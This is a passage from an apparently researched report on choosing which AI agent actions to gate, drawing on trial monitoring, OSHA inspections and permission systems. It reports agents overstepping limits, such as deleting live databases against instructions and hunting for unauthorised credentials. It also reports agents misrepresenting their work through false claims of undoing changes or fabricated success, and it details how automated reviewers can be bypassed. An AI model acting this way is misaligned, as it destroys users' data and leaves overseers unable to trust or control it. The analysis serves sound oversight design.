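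Even in ADAMON's lighter version, monitors still planned to visit every site and check at least some data there, and the trials' central offices ran at least basic checks across all sites. Some central checks use statistics to look for unusual patterns, and *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, counts these among the kinds of monitoring with stronger evidence. For the shop owner, the closest equivalent would be an automated reviewer for all 200 actions, a quick look at samples of the routine work, and a careful look at the six high-risk actions.

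One study in the Cochrane review compared sites that had annual visits with sites that had none, while central and local checks continued at both. Major or critical problems were found for 6.4% of patients at the visited sites and 3.8% at the others. The sites without visits therefore probably had problems that nobody found, but the review reports that none of the missed problems seriously affected patient safety or the trial's results. The visits cost about $2 million.

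### Do warning signs find the worst sites?

ADAMON compared two amounts of monitoring but didn't test whether the sites that got extra attention were the ones that needed it. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) tested this in the TEMPER study, reported in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*.

In three large cancer trials, the coordinating staff scored each site on warning signs such as missing forms, slow answers to questions about data, departures from the treatment plan, and general concern about the site. They used the scores to choose which sites to visit, as they normally would. Researchers matched each of 42 sites chosen this way with a low-scoring site that had a similar number of patients and a similar start date. Monitors then visited both sites, usually within four weeks of each other, and made the same planned checks.

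The main question was how often a visit revealed at least one major or critical problem that the coordinating staff didn't already know about.

| Problems counted | High-scoring sites | Low-scoring sites | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major or critical | 88% | 81% | 7 (−8 to 23) |
| Major or critical, leaving out repeat consent | 86% | 60% | 26 (8 to 44) |
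| Critical only | 36% | 19% | 17 (−2 to 35) |
| Critical only, leaving out repeat consent | 29% | 12% | 17 (0 to 34) |

On the main measure, the warning signs barely separated the two groups of sites. Most of the problems concerned consent, and most of those arose when sites were slow to get patients' consent again after treatment information changed, typically through minor updates about side effects. Before the first analysis, a committee that didn't know which sites had high scores recommended a second comparison that left out repeat-consent problems. That comparison shows a clear difference. It is more convincing than one chosen after seeing the results, but it was not the study's main test.

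Critical problems matter most because they could seriously affect patients or cast doubt on key data. They appeared about twice as often at high-scoring sites, although the study was too small to rule out chance. Using the warning signs to choose sites therefore probably finds more serious problems per visit, but visiting only the high-scoring sites could still miss most of them.

Suppose a trial has 100 sites and inspectors visit only the 20 with high scores. At the rates TEMPER found, they would uncover critical problems at about seven of those sites and miss them at about 15 of the other 80. The number missed could be higher, because TEMPER chose low-scoring sites for comparison.

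The same arithmetic applies to agents. Let *s* be the share of all steps that people mark, and let *k* be the expected harm from a marked step divided by the expected harm from an unmarked one. Then the marked steps account for this share of the harm:

*h* = *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*).

For the 100 sites, *s* is 0.2 and *k* is about 1.9, so *h* is only 0.32. For the four short phases of flight, excluding accidents on the ground, *s* is 0.06 and *k* is about 49, so *h* is 0.76. The shop owner marks six of 200 actions, so *s* is 0.03. Those six would have to be about 32 times as harmful on average as the others to account for even half the expected harm.

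They might well be. In the earlier example, a database change had an expected loss of $100 and an ordinary edit 50 cents, so *k* was 200. If all six marked actions had an expected loss of $100 and all the others 50 cents, *h* would be 0.86. But those figures were invented, whereas TEMPER measured how well experienced staff could pick out bad sites.

It also tested the individual warning signs. Only slow answers to data questions, departures from the trial plan and general concern showed even a modest link with serious problems. Missing forms and unusually high recruitment, both common reasons for a visit, had no clear value. Ratings that staff at the coordinating unit gave sites before the visits didn't clearly predict the results either. Sites tended to have fewer serious problems when the research nurse handled more of the trial's tasks, but this wasn't one of the warning signs.

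Stenning and colleagues learned this only because monitors also visited the low-scoring sites. If monitors had visited only the high-scoring sites, they would have found serious problems on 88% of visits, and the researchers might have concluded that the warning signs worked very well. An owner who reviews only an agent's high-risk steps could make the same mistake, because finding many errors in those steps wouldn't show that the others were safe.

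Other evidence on targeting is mixed. Cochrane combined two studies of visits prompted by warning signs and found them 1.83 times as likely to uncover serious problems. The confidence interval runs from 0.51 to 6.55, so these visits could be anywhere from about half as likely to more than six times as likely to uncover such problems.

*Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* found that, in a sample of 43 studies, high-risk studies unexpectedly had fewer problems, perhaps because researchers plan them more carefully. Monitors still have reason to check high-risk studies, since a single error there may do more damage.

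### Do targeted inspections prevent harm?

Finding a problem helps only if somebody fixes it. The best evidence on actual harm comes from workplace inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA and its state partners are responsible for about 8 million workplaces and visit less than 1% of them.

From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme that listed workplaces for inspection if their injury rates had been high two years earlier. Many local offices couldn't inspect every workplace on their list, so software chose some at random. This let researchers compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that, only by chance, were not chosen.

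Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* that each OSHA inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. They valued the benefit at about $125,000, 35 times the inspection's cost to OSHA.

The 9% figure depends on a correction for workplaces whose inspections didn't match their assignment. Four years later, about a fifth of the chosen workplaces hadn't been inspected under the programme, while more than a quarter of the others had. Without the correction, comparing all chosen workplaces with all the others gives a fall of only about 3.5%. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that the researchers' pre-planned analysis found a 3% fall among chosen workplaces and 4% among those that inspectors visited.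 The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), and Arnold Ventures calls it "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence".

An earlier California study, *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012), found a similar effect when it compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, with a confidence interval from about 2% to 18%, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The US Department of Labor's appraisal of the study, published under the same title, rates its evidence of cause and effect as moderate because the researchers had to pick the comparison group themselves, although the inspections were random.

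A third study, *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016), used a randomised trial with 2,520 worksites and a second analysis of OSHA's injury survey, and found no significant effect. But it could rule out only reductions of more than about 40%, so its result is compatible with the others. Inspections probably prevent injuries, and the effect is more likely to be a few percent than a large fraction.

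These studies show the value of inspecting a workplace, but they don't compare targeted inspections with uniform ones. OSHA chose workplaces by lottery from a list of dangerous ones, so the results can't show what would have happened if it had chosen at random from all workplaces. Johnson and colleagues used the lottery data to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections by ranking workplaces differently.

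| How OSHA might rank workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Injury rate two years earlier (the actual rule) | 1.0 |
| Injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 |
| Injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 |
| Predicted effect of an inspection | 2.2 |

The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, by the same researchers, estimates the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade. The figure is calculated from past data, since OSHA never tried the other rankings. Even so, choosing different workplaces could not double the benefit unless inspections did much more good in some places than in others, and this variation makes targeting worthwhile.

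Most of the gain came from using a longer record. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) points out that injury rates fluctuate from year to year. A firm with one bad year in twenty may land on OSHA's list after it has already fixed the cause. Several bad years are more likely to indicate a lasting problem. For an agent, too, a few months of recorded errors would be a better basis for choosing where to put gates than one alarming incident.

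The last row of the table ranks workplaces by how much an inspection would help rather than by how dangerous they are. For OSHA, the two rankings gave nearly the same benefit, but they could differ more for agents. For example, an owner who can't read database commands would gain more from a tested backup than from a gate on the riskiest command.

Past records are also an incomplete guide to risk. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that already follow the rules and misses firms that report injuries inaccurately or have hazards that haven't yet hurt anyone badly.

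The claim that targeting saves effort has the best support of the three, because ADAMON tested it in a randomised comparison and independent auditors measured the result. Whether targeting finds more problems per check depends on how good the warning signs are, and in TEMPER they were mediocre. The evidence that targeting reduces harm is indirect. Experiments suggest that inspections prevent some injuries, and calculations suggest that better choices of where to inspect would prevent more.

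### Pipes wear, but models change

Risk-based inspection works best when the past predicts the future well. A pipe that lost a tenth of a millimetre of metal last year will probably lose about the same next year if nothing in the plant changes. Workplaces are also fairly stable. When Johnson and colleagues trained their ranking on data from 2001 to 2006 and applied it to workplaces listed from 2007 to 2010, it worked about as well as one trained on the whole period.

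An agent's model can be replaced overnight, and the new model may stop making an old mistake and start making a different one, even though the task, the tools and the list of high-risk steps are the same. The old model's error record is then a poor guide to the new model's errors, much as a pipe's corrosion record becomes less useful when the plant starts pumping a different liquid through it. API 580 calls for a fresh assessment after that kind of change to a plant.

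Building a new record could take a long time. The earlier example assumed one database change in 500 goes wrong. To be 95% confident that a new model's error rate is no higher than that, the shop would need to see about 1,500 changes in a row without an error. At three changes per job and one job a week, this would take almost ten years. The agent's developer may see that many changes in a day across all its customers, but it would have to find out which ones were wrong.

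Estimates of consequence are much more reliable than estimates of probability. Deleting the only copy of the shop's orders does the same damage whichever model is responsible. The damage depends on backups, spending limits and the number of customers, which the owner can check without knowing anything about the model. It therefore makes sense to choose gates mainly by consequence and to treat estimates of an agent's error rate as provisional. If the probability estimates are unreliable, a low one shouldn't be enough to remove a gate from a step that could ruin the business.

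ADAMON's approach to new sites could be applied to new models. In intermediate-risk trials, monitors visited each site soon after it had enrolled its first one or two patients, decided whether it had noticeable problems, and reviewed that judgement every year. The shop owner could review all of a new model's work on its first few jobs, including the ordinary edits, and then review less if those jobs went well. This early review can reveal common mistakes, such as repeatedly misreading discount rules, but it can't rule out rare disasters.

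Unlike pipes, workplaces could in principle react to an inspection plan, so Johnson and colleagues looked for signs that they did. Workplaces just above the cutoff for OSHA's list were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below. But among workplaces that inspectors didn't visit, those above the cutoff had no fewer injuries afterwards. Firms also didn't seem to adjust their reported injuries to stay below the cutoff.

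But firms would have found it hard to predict the cutoffs, which usually changed every year, and OSHA didn't tell them they were on the list until an inspector arrived. An agent may know much more about its own checks. The list of actions that need approval may be in its instructions or in a settings file it can read, and each time a check stops it, it learns that the action needs approval.

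## Do agents do most of their damage at foreseeable steps?

The most serious known accidents with AI agents usually ended in an action that a sensible list of high-risk steps would have included, such as deleting a live database. Smaller failures fit this pattern less well. Only about a quarter of the safety failures that researchers confirmed in user reports about coding agents involved a destructive command. Neither finding shows how much harm the shop owner's six gates could stop. A table like Boeing's requires both a record of what went wrong and a count of everything agents did, and so far each source has only one.

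### A million ordinary actions

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use comes closest to a full count. It used the random sample of nearly a million actions mentioned earlier, from the public API that thousands of other companies and developers use to build agents on Claude. It also used data from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions instead of single actions, though almost all of those sessions involve programming.

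For each API action, Claude judged from the context whether the agent had safeguards, whether a person was involved, and whether anyone could undo the result. Agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, took 80% of the actions, and 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. Actual human oversight is probably lower, because Anthropic's manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

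The 0.8% of actions that appeared irreversible come to about 8,000 in this sample. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, and most such emails do no harm. The 0.8% estimates the share of steps that a list of irreversible actions would mark (*s* in the earlier formula), not how much harm those steps cause. At *s* = 0.008, the marked actions would have to be 124 times as harmful on average as the others to account for half the harm. They may well be that harmful, but Anthropic didn't measure harm.

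Claude also scored the risk of each action from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm), and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, autonomous cryptocurrency trading 2.2, and routine system health checks 1.1. The highest average Anthropic lists is 6.0, for planting hidden code to steal access keys, although it suspects that many of the riskiest-looking actions were tests.

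These scores are a model's judgements, not accident statistics. They help rank actions, but a score of 4 doesn't mean twice the danger of a score of 2. Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data because of privacy constraints, and couldn't tell whether a trade was real or simulated. The rater also comes from the same family of models as the agents, so it may miss the same risks that they miss.

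In the Claude Code data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, a technology news site, says of the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, so the rise in interventions doesn't show that they are better at catching dangerous actions.

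The agent also stops itself to ask clarifying questions. It does this over twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest, and more often than users interrupt it. But it seldom stops because a step is risky. Only 11% of its stops are to get approval or confirmation before acting, while 35% are to offer a choice of approaches and 21% to gather test results or diagnostic information.

Users most often interrupt to supply missing context or corrections (32%), or because the agent is slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In another 7% of cases they want to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deployment. Taking over is a simple way to keep a risky step in human hands without an approval gate.

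### Five incidents

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the system. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent had been told repeatedly not to make changes. *SNARE* (2026), a paper on testing coding agents for overeager behaviour, cites a loss of 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a post in which Replit's chief executive acknowledged that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database".

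In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that serves car-rental businesses. It did so in nine seconds, with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who posts as lifeof_jer, described the event a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

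The agent had been doing a routine job in staging, a separate environment for testing. According to an account on the website bubbles.town, it ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It then searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token was meant for managing web addresses, but it also let its holder delete live data. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same volume as the data.

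The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands without the user's approval. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. A model's explanation after the event doesn't establish what caused the action, though a wrong guess would fit the sequence of events. Railway later helped PocketOS recover data.

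The third case is disputed. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service in December 2025. According to Reuters' summary of the report, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon's reply, which blamed misconfigured access controls, not AI. The interruption affected only the service customers use to track their cloud costs, in one region of mainland China.

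Much of this dispute is about who was to blame. Amazon told reporters that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. It also said Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (2026), adds that the engineer didn't need a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

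In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reports that backups saved only part of the data and treats the case as a lesson in the danger of unrestricted permissions.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a less dramatic case from September 2025. A developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live web service and told it not to modify anything already there. The model changed a configuration file, which stopped the system from starting, and then falsely reported that it had undone the change. It also added a library without checking that the service could run it, and pushed the code before the developer had verified it. The live system crashed, and the developer had to restore an earlier version.

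| Incident | Harmful action | Would a sensible list name it? | Was there a gate? | Where the error began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Deleting live data | Yes | No approval for each command, only an instruction to change nothing | Unclear, but the agent could already reach live data |
| PocketOS | Deleting a storage volume | Yes | Cursor advertised guardrails, which failed; Railway had no confirmation step | The response to the credential mismatch, before the token search |
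| Kiro | Deleting and recreating a live environment | Yes | Kiro asks by default, but nobody else had to approve | The engineer's permissions, according to Amazon |
| Claude Opus 5 | Destroying a live database | Yes, if the check could tell live from test | None reported | The mistaken belief about which database it was |
| Live web service | Changing settings and adding an unsuitable library | The deployment, but not the edits | The agent didn't wait for the user to verify the code | Ordinary edits |

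A gate that held the action for a well-informed person to review could probably have prevented the first four incidents, but none of them had one, as far as the accounts show. The incidents are therefore evidence that gates were missing or weak at obvious places, but they are poor evidence of how well a good gate works. They also show that an instruction can't substitute for a gate, because the agents at Replit and PocketOS were able to ignore theirs.

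The web service would have been harder to protect. At a deployment gate, the developer would have had to spot one changed setting and one unsuitable library, even though the agent was reporting that it had put everything back.

These five also aren't a fair sample of what goes wrong, because news outlets report lost data, as in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, but not a slightly wrong invoice total.

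### Smaller failures and near misses

Al Hasan and Biswas looked for less newsworthy failures. They collected 16,586 reports from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report problems, and confirmed 547 safety failures that happened during ordinary use of coding tools. They labelled 134 of these failures, or 24%, as destructive operations, meaning irreversible commands that delete data, code or system files without authorisation. A failure could have more than one label.

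A sensible list might also cover leaked secrets (44 incidents), damage to the computer or deployment setup (24) and excessive cloud purchases (2). Adding these raises the share to at most 37%, since some incidents may carry two of the labels. In another 100 incidents, the agent got around an access restriction, and a firmer gate might have stopped some of those too.

Other common failures don't happen at steps that obviously belong on a list of high-risk steps. The agent lost track of earlier context in 89 incidents, claimed without evidence to have done something in 86, and wrote insecure code in 41. One agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, destroying 23 days of work. Each edit in such a session may look much like the 120 coding actions that the shop owner leaves unreviewed.

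These counts don't directly measure *h*, the share of harm that good checks at the marked steps could stop. Deleting one database can do more damage than a hundred bad edits, so destructive commands probably account for more than 24% of the harm. But users notice a deletion quickly and may never notice an insecure line of code, so the count may overstate how common destructive commands are among all failures.

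Some foreseeable actions are hard to recognise. In one report, an agent setting up a small development dataset chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month. The developer found out six months later, from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. A list that included purchases would cover this case only if the check recognised a setup command as a purchase.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar cases from an internal incident log. One agent deleted shared branches of code after misinterpreting an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. A sensible list of high-risk steps would include the deletion and the database change. The upload is a less obvious candidate, because agents often have legitimate reasons to copy files to a company's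 own machines.

Anthropic gives further examples adapted from the log:

- When a user said "cancel my job", the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.
- When a deployment failed a preliminary check, the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.
- When an agent hit a login error, it searched through settings and configuration files for other access tokens.

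The PocketOS agent also searched for a token before it deleted anything. A list of high-risk steps that included using any credential not supplied for the task could have stopped it before the deletion request. Unlike a gate on deletions alone, this gate works whatever the agent plans to do with the credential.

Anthropic attributes the log's cases to overeagerness, in which an agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow. It distinguishes this from honest mistakes about how far an action's effects reach, from prompt injection, and from a model pursuing a goal of its own. Overeager actions are hard to predict from the task description because the agent adds them when it meets an obstacle.

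### Where errors begin

Public accounts of incidents rarely include every step. Researchers who study failure attribution look for the decisive error in complete logs of failed runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) defines this error as a step where the right action, followed by correct work, would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts as the origin of the failure.

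*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,184 failed runs by seven models on command-line tasks. Claude drafted the labels, and two people independently reviewed each failed run. The median failed run had 27 steps, and the median decisive error came at step 7. Half of the runs could no longer be recovered by about step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16.

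At step 2 of one run, an agent tried to enter the folder that held a project's code. The command failed without an error message, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong place. The mistake became visible only at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project and got an error. A reviewer who looked only at that final command would have thought it was reasonable.

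Mistaken beliefs like this one were the most common problem. In 58% of failed runs, the agent had access to the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. Acting on an unchecked assumption was the largest single cause, at 31%.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found an even longer gap in 88 runs by teams of agents that answered research questions. The median error began 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the full sample of 95 failures, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but the agents seldom acted on it.

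Claude did all the labelling for Wang and colleagues, and no human checked it, so the exact figures are uncertain. In 59% of the 88 runs, though, the step Claude labelled as the origin was within one step of the decisive error that people had marked in an earlier dataset. Claude placed the origin earlier than people did in 37 runs, often because the plan already contained the wrong assumption.

Automated tools tend to err in the other direction, by picking a step that is too late. *TrajAudit* (2026) reports that its tool found the decisive step in 19% to 26% of cases when that step fell in the first fifth of a run, compared with 54% to 57% when it fell near the middle. The tool often picked a later step, where the flawed plan first became visible. An owner who used a tool like this to decide where to put gates could put them too late.

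Errors cluster near the start of a run, but far less than aviation accidents cluster around takeoff and landing. If half of all errors begin in the first 18% of a run, they are about 4.6 times as dense there as in the rest. Fatal accidents were 49 times as dense in the four short phases of flight as in the rest. Wang and colleagues also labelled the earliest fault that led to each failure, which makes errors appear earlier than they would under a looser definition.

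Failure attribution measures unfinished or incorrect work, not damage. The runs took place in test environments, and Wang and colleagues found no case of harm to an outside system. Zhao and colleagues began collecting runs in May 2025, with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Current models can handle much longer tasks, so the gap may have changed.

A gate can still be useful after a long gap. An approver could question the PocketOS agent's volume deletion without knowing what led to it, because a deletion is out of place in a routine staging job. But when the owner expects the gated action, such as deploying the checkout fix, the approver can catch the mistake only by finding the earlier error. A gate could stop a large fraction of the harm from unexpected destructive commands, but a much smaller fraction from faulty work that the owner asked for. The *d* in the earlier arithmetic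 is an average of these two fractions.

False reports make the second task harder. Zhao and colleagues found that in 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence, usually once it could no longer recover. An approver who relies on the agent's summary of its tests may be reading a false claim.

### Knowing the action but not the moment

An agent's owner can often foresee what kind of action will be dangerous but not when it will happen, unlike a pilot, who knows which parts of a flight are dangerous and when they will come. Anyone could have listed deleting a live database as a high-risk action for Replit's agent, but the agent did it during a code freeze, when a deletion seems least likely. At PocketOS, the deletion happened during a routine staging job that didn't require touching live data.

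The shop owner's table includes six high-risk actions, all of them planned. If the owner watches only those six, an agent that meets a login error at action 60 could delete the order records while the owner is at lunch. The list therefore has to work as a standing rule that stops certain kinds of action whenever they occur.

This makes the approver's job harder than a pilot's in one way, because a flight crew can prepare for landing during cruise, but an approver can't prepare for a deletion that isn't in the plan. The approval request therefore has to supply the context, including which system the action would affect and the agent's reason for it.

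A gate also has to describe the action's real effect. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to the agent's mishandling of junctions, which are folder links that point to a folder stored elsewhere. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that the agent was allegedly Claude Code. If a gate showed only the name of the folder to delete, a careful person could approve the command without knowing that it would affect other files.

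Even automated monitors have trouble recognising when a run has gone wrong. Zhao and colleagues gave a separate model the early part of runs and asked whether each was already beyond recovery. Its flags were correct 82% of the time, but it caught at most 29% of the runs that were beyond recovery and flagged no more than 9% of failures before they reached that point. It did better when it was given the task's requirements, because many mistakes look like sensible work unless the reader knows what the user asked for.

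### What the missing denominator hides

Boeing can divide accidents by flight time because it has figures for both. Kumar and colleagues' registry contains 487 agent-related events made public from 2022 to 2026, but nobody knows how many agent runs took place in that time. Without that number, we can't tell from the registry how often agents cause harm or which kinds of action are most dangerous.

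Suppose 60 of 100 reported incidents involve deletions. If deletions make up 0.5% of all actions, each one is about 300 times as likely to end in an incident as any other action, which would justify requiring the owner's approval for every deletion. But if agents delete temporary files all day and deletions make up 20% of actions, each one is only 6 times as likely to end in an incident. The same rule would then give the owner 40 prompts in a 200-action job, nearly all of them about harmless files.

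Estimating *h* requires a fair sample of harm, though not a count of all actions. Public reports don't provide such a sample, because the share of harmful events in them depends heavily on who publishes. Among the 336 events in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved actual harm, and most of the others were demonstrations or vulnerability reports. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten websites that supplied the most records, the share rose to 40%.

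The same problem makes approval gates look more effective than the evidence supports. Actual harm occurred in 8% of the registry's events involving agents that needed approval, compared with 54% for fully autonomous ones. But the first group contains 25 events, and 23 of them were research demonstrations or reports of vulnerabilities, which seldom involve real victims. Kumar and colleagues warn that the difference isn't evidence that autonomy affects the rate of harm. They also note that people rarely report controls that worked, so a gate that stopped a deletion would probably never appear in the registry.

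These incidents also don't show that agents are more dangerous than the people or software they replace. The Kiro interruption was much less severe than a 15-hour Amazon outage in October 2025, which took many customers' apps and websites offline. Engadget reports that Amazon blamed the October outage on a bug in its automation software. A fair comparison would need the number of changes that agents, engineers and ordinary scripts each made to similar systems, and the damage those changes caused.

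AI developers are best placed to collect such figures, but they would have to connect actions with their consequences. Anthropic has a sample of nearly a million API actions, but the sample doesn't record which ones did damage. It also has an incident log, but hasn't published how many runs the log covers. Because it can't reliably link separate API requests into a single session, it often can't trace a harmful action back to the step where the error began.

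## How do permission systems choose which actions to check?

Developers have no table like Boeing's showing which agent actions do the most harm, so their products use other methods to choose what to check. Some apply fixed rules to certain types of action, some score each action for risk and reversibility, and some use an automated reviewer that reads the context. Most current products combine these methods because an action's type is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

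### One command, three outcomes

The command `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` deletes everything in a folder without asking for confirmation. It takes the folder's name from a variable called DIR, so the text of the command is the same no matter which folder it acts on.

| What DIR contains | What the command deletes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A folder of old test results | Files that the next test run will recreate | No harm |
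| The folder of the shop's product photos | Photos that have no backup | Permanent loss |
| Nothing, because an earlier step failed to set it | Everything the agent can delete, starting from the top of the file system | Possibly the loss of the whole machine |

A rule that stops every deletion would interrupt the shop owner over old test results, but one that allows every deletion would let the agent erase the computer. Uploads have the same problem. Anthropic points out that the same "push", which uploads code to a shared store called a repository, can be routine if the repository is private or a leak if it is public.

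Permission to use a tool doesn't cover every action an agent can take with it. The PocketOS agent held a valid access token when it deleted the company's data, but nobody had authorised it to use the token for that. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a system should therefore authorise each action when the agent attempts it, instead of granting broad trust at the start.

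### Fixed rules

A fixed rule matches the name of a tool or the text of a command and always treats a match the same way. In Claude Code, users can write rules that allow an action, block it or force a permission prompt. Anthropic explains that the program rather than the model enforces these rules, so an agent can't get an exception by arguing for one. The shop owner could write a rule that forces a prompt before every deployment, no matter how many jobs the agent has already done.

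Fixed rules can take some account of an action's target. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code keeps a list of critical locations, including the top of the file system and the user's home folder, and no user rule can pre-approve deleting them with `rm`. It also treats the command in the table as a critical deletion, because the variable might be empty. But the list can't be used to identify the product photos as critical, because their value depends on whether the owner has a backup.

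Rules based on an action's type also depend on accurate labels. According to *Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI's Codex always asks for approval before it uses a connected app's tool that is labeled destructive. If the tool's maker left that label off, this rule would not apply.

Users loosen their rules to avoid interruptions, and a rule meant to exempt one harmless type of action can end up exempting almost everything. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that pre-approved some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). It reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

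### Scores for risk and reversibility

Scoring replaces the yes-or-no rule with an estimate. In its simplest form, the system should ask a person when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the action goes wrong, *L* is the resulting loss, *d* is the fraction of such harm that the approver would stop, and *c* is the cost of asking. Irreversibility raises *L*, because nobody can recover part of the loss afterwards.

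In the earlier example, the shop's database change had an expected loss of $100 and an ordinary edit had one of 50 cents. If the owner catches half of the errors, reviewing the database change saves $50 on average. Five minutes of the owner's time might cost $5, so the review is worthwhile. Spending the same five minutes on an ordinary edit would save only 25 cents.

Since *p* is uncertain for a new model, a low estimate of it could cancel out an enormous *L*. Codex's reviewer guards against this by refusing critical-risk actions outright. Critical is the highest of the four risk levels OpenAI describes, and the reviewer considers the level together with what the user has authorised. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them, and high-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user.

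A score can also adapt to the user. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a research system that uses a person's past approvals to learn when to ask for permission. In its evaluation, one test persona approved 95% of requests. The system inferred that this user wanted fewer check-ins and stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans. Certain danger signs, such as changes to security-sensitive files, still forced a check.

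It is risky for a permission system to learn from users' approvals if people approve without reading, as Anthropic suspects many Claude Code users do by reflex. A system that treated those clicks as considered judgements would ask less and less often, even though users hadn't judged the actions safe. It would then ask a person mainly when an action matched one of its fixed danger signs.

### Claude Code's auto mode, step by step

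Auto mode combines fixed rules with an automated reviewer. In Anthropic's own trial, the reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic described the original design in March 2026 and has changed parts of it since.

The user's own rules apply first. But when a session enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as blanket permission to run Python. Narrow rules still apply, such as permission to run a particular test command.

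The next tier contains actions that Claude Code allows without review. Tools that only read or search files normally belong here because they can't change anything, although Claude Code asks the user the first time the agent reads something outside its working folders. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the reviewer, because version control (software that records every change to the code) lets people inspect them later. The exceptions are edits to files that could affect the agent's own permissions, the version history or how the computer starts programs.

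The reviewer handles nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. A model first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the first decision is to block, the same model then reviews the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions pass the first check, so the slower one runs only occasionally.

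If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent is supposed to find a safer way to do the job, not a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to permission prompts until the user approves the prompted action. If no user is present, the blocked action doesn't happen and the agent carries on, whereas the March version ended the run.

The limit on repeated blocks protects against a persistent agent, but only partly. Suppose an agent tries three different harmful actions and the reviewer misses each with a probability of 17%, the miss rate in Anthropic's March test. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one action gets through before a person is asked is

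1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%.

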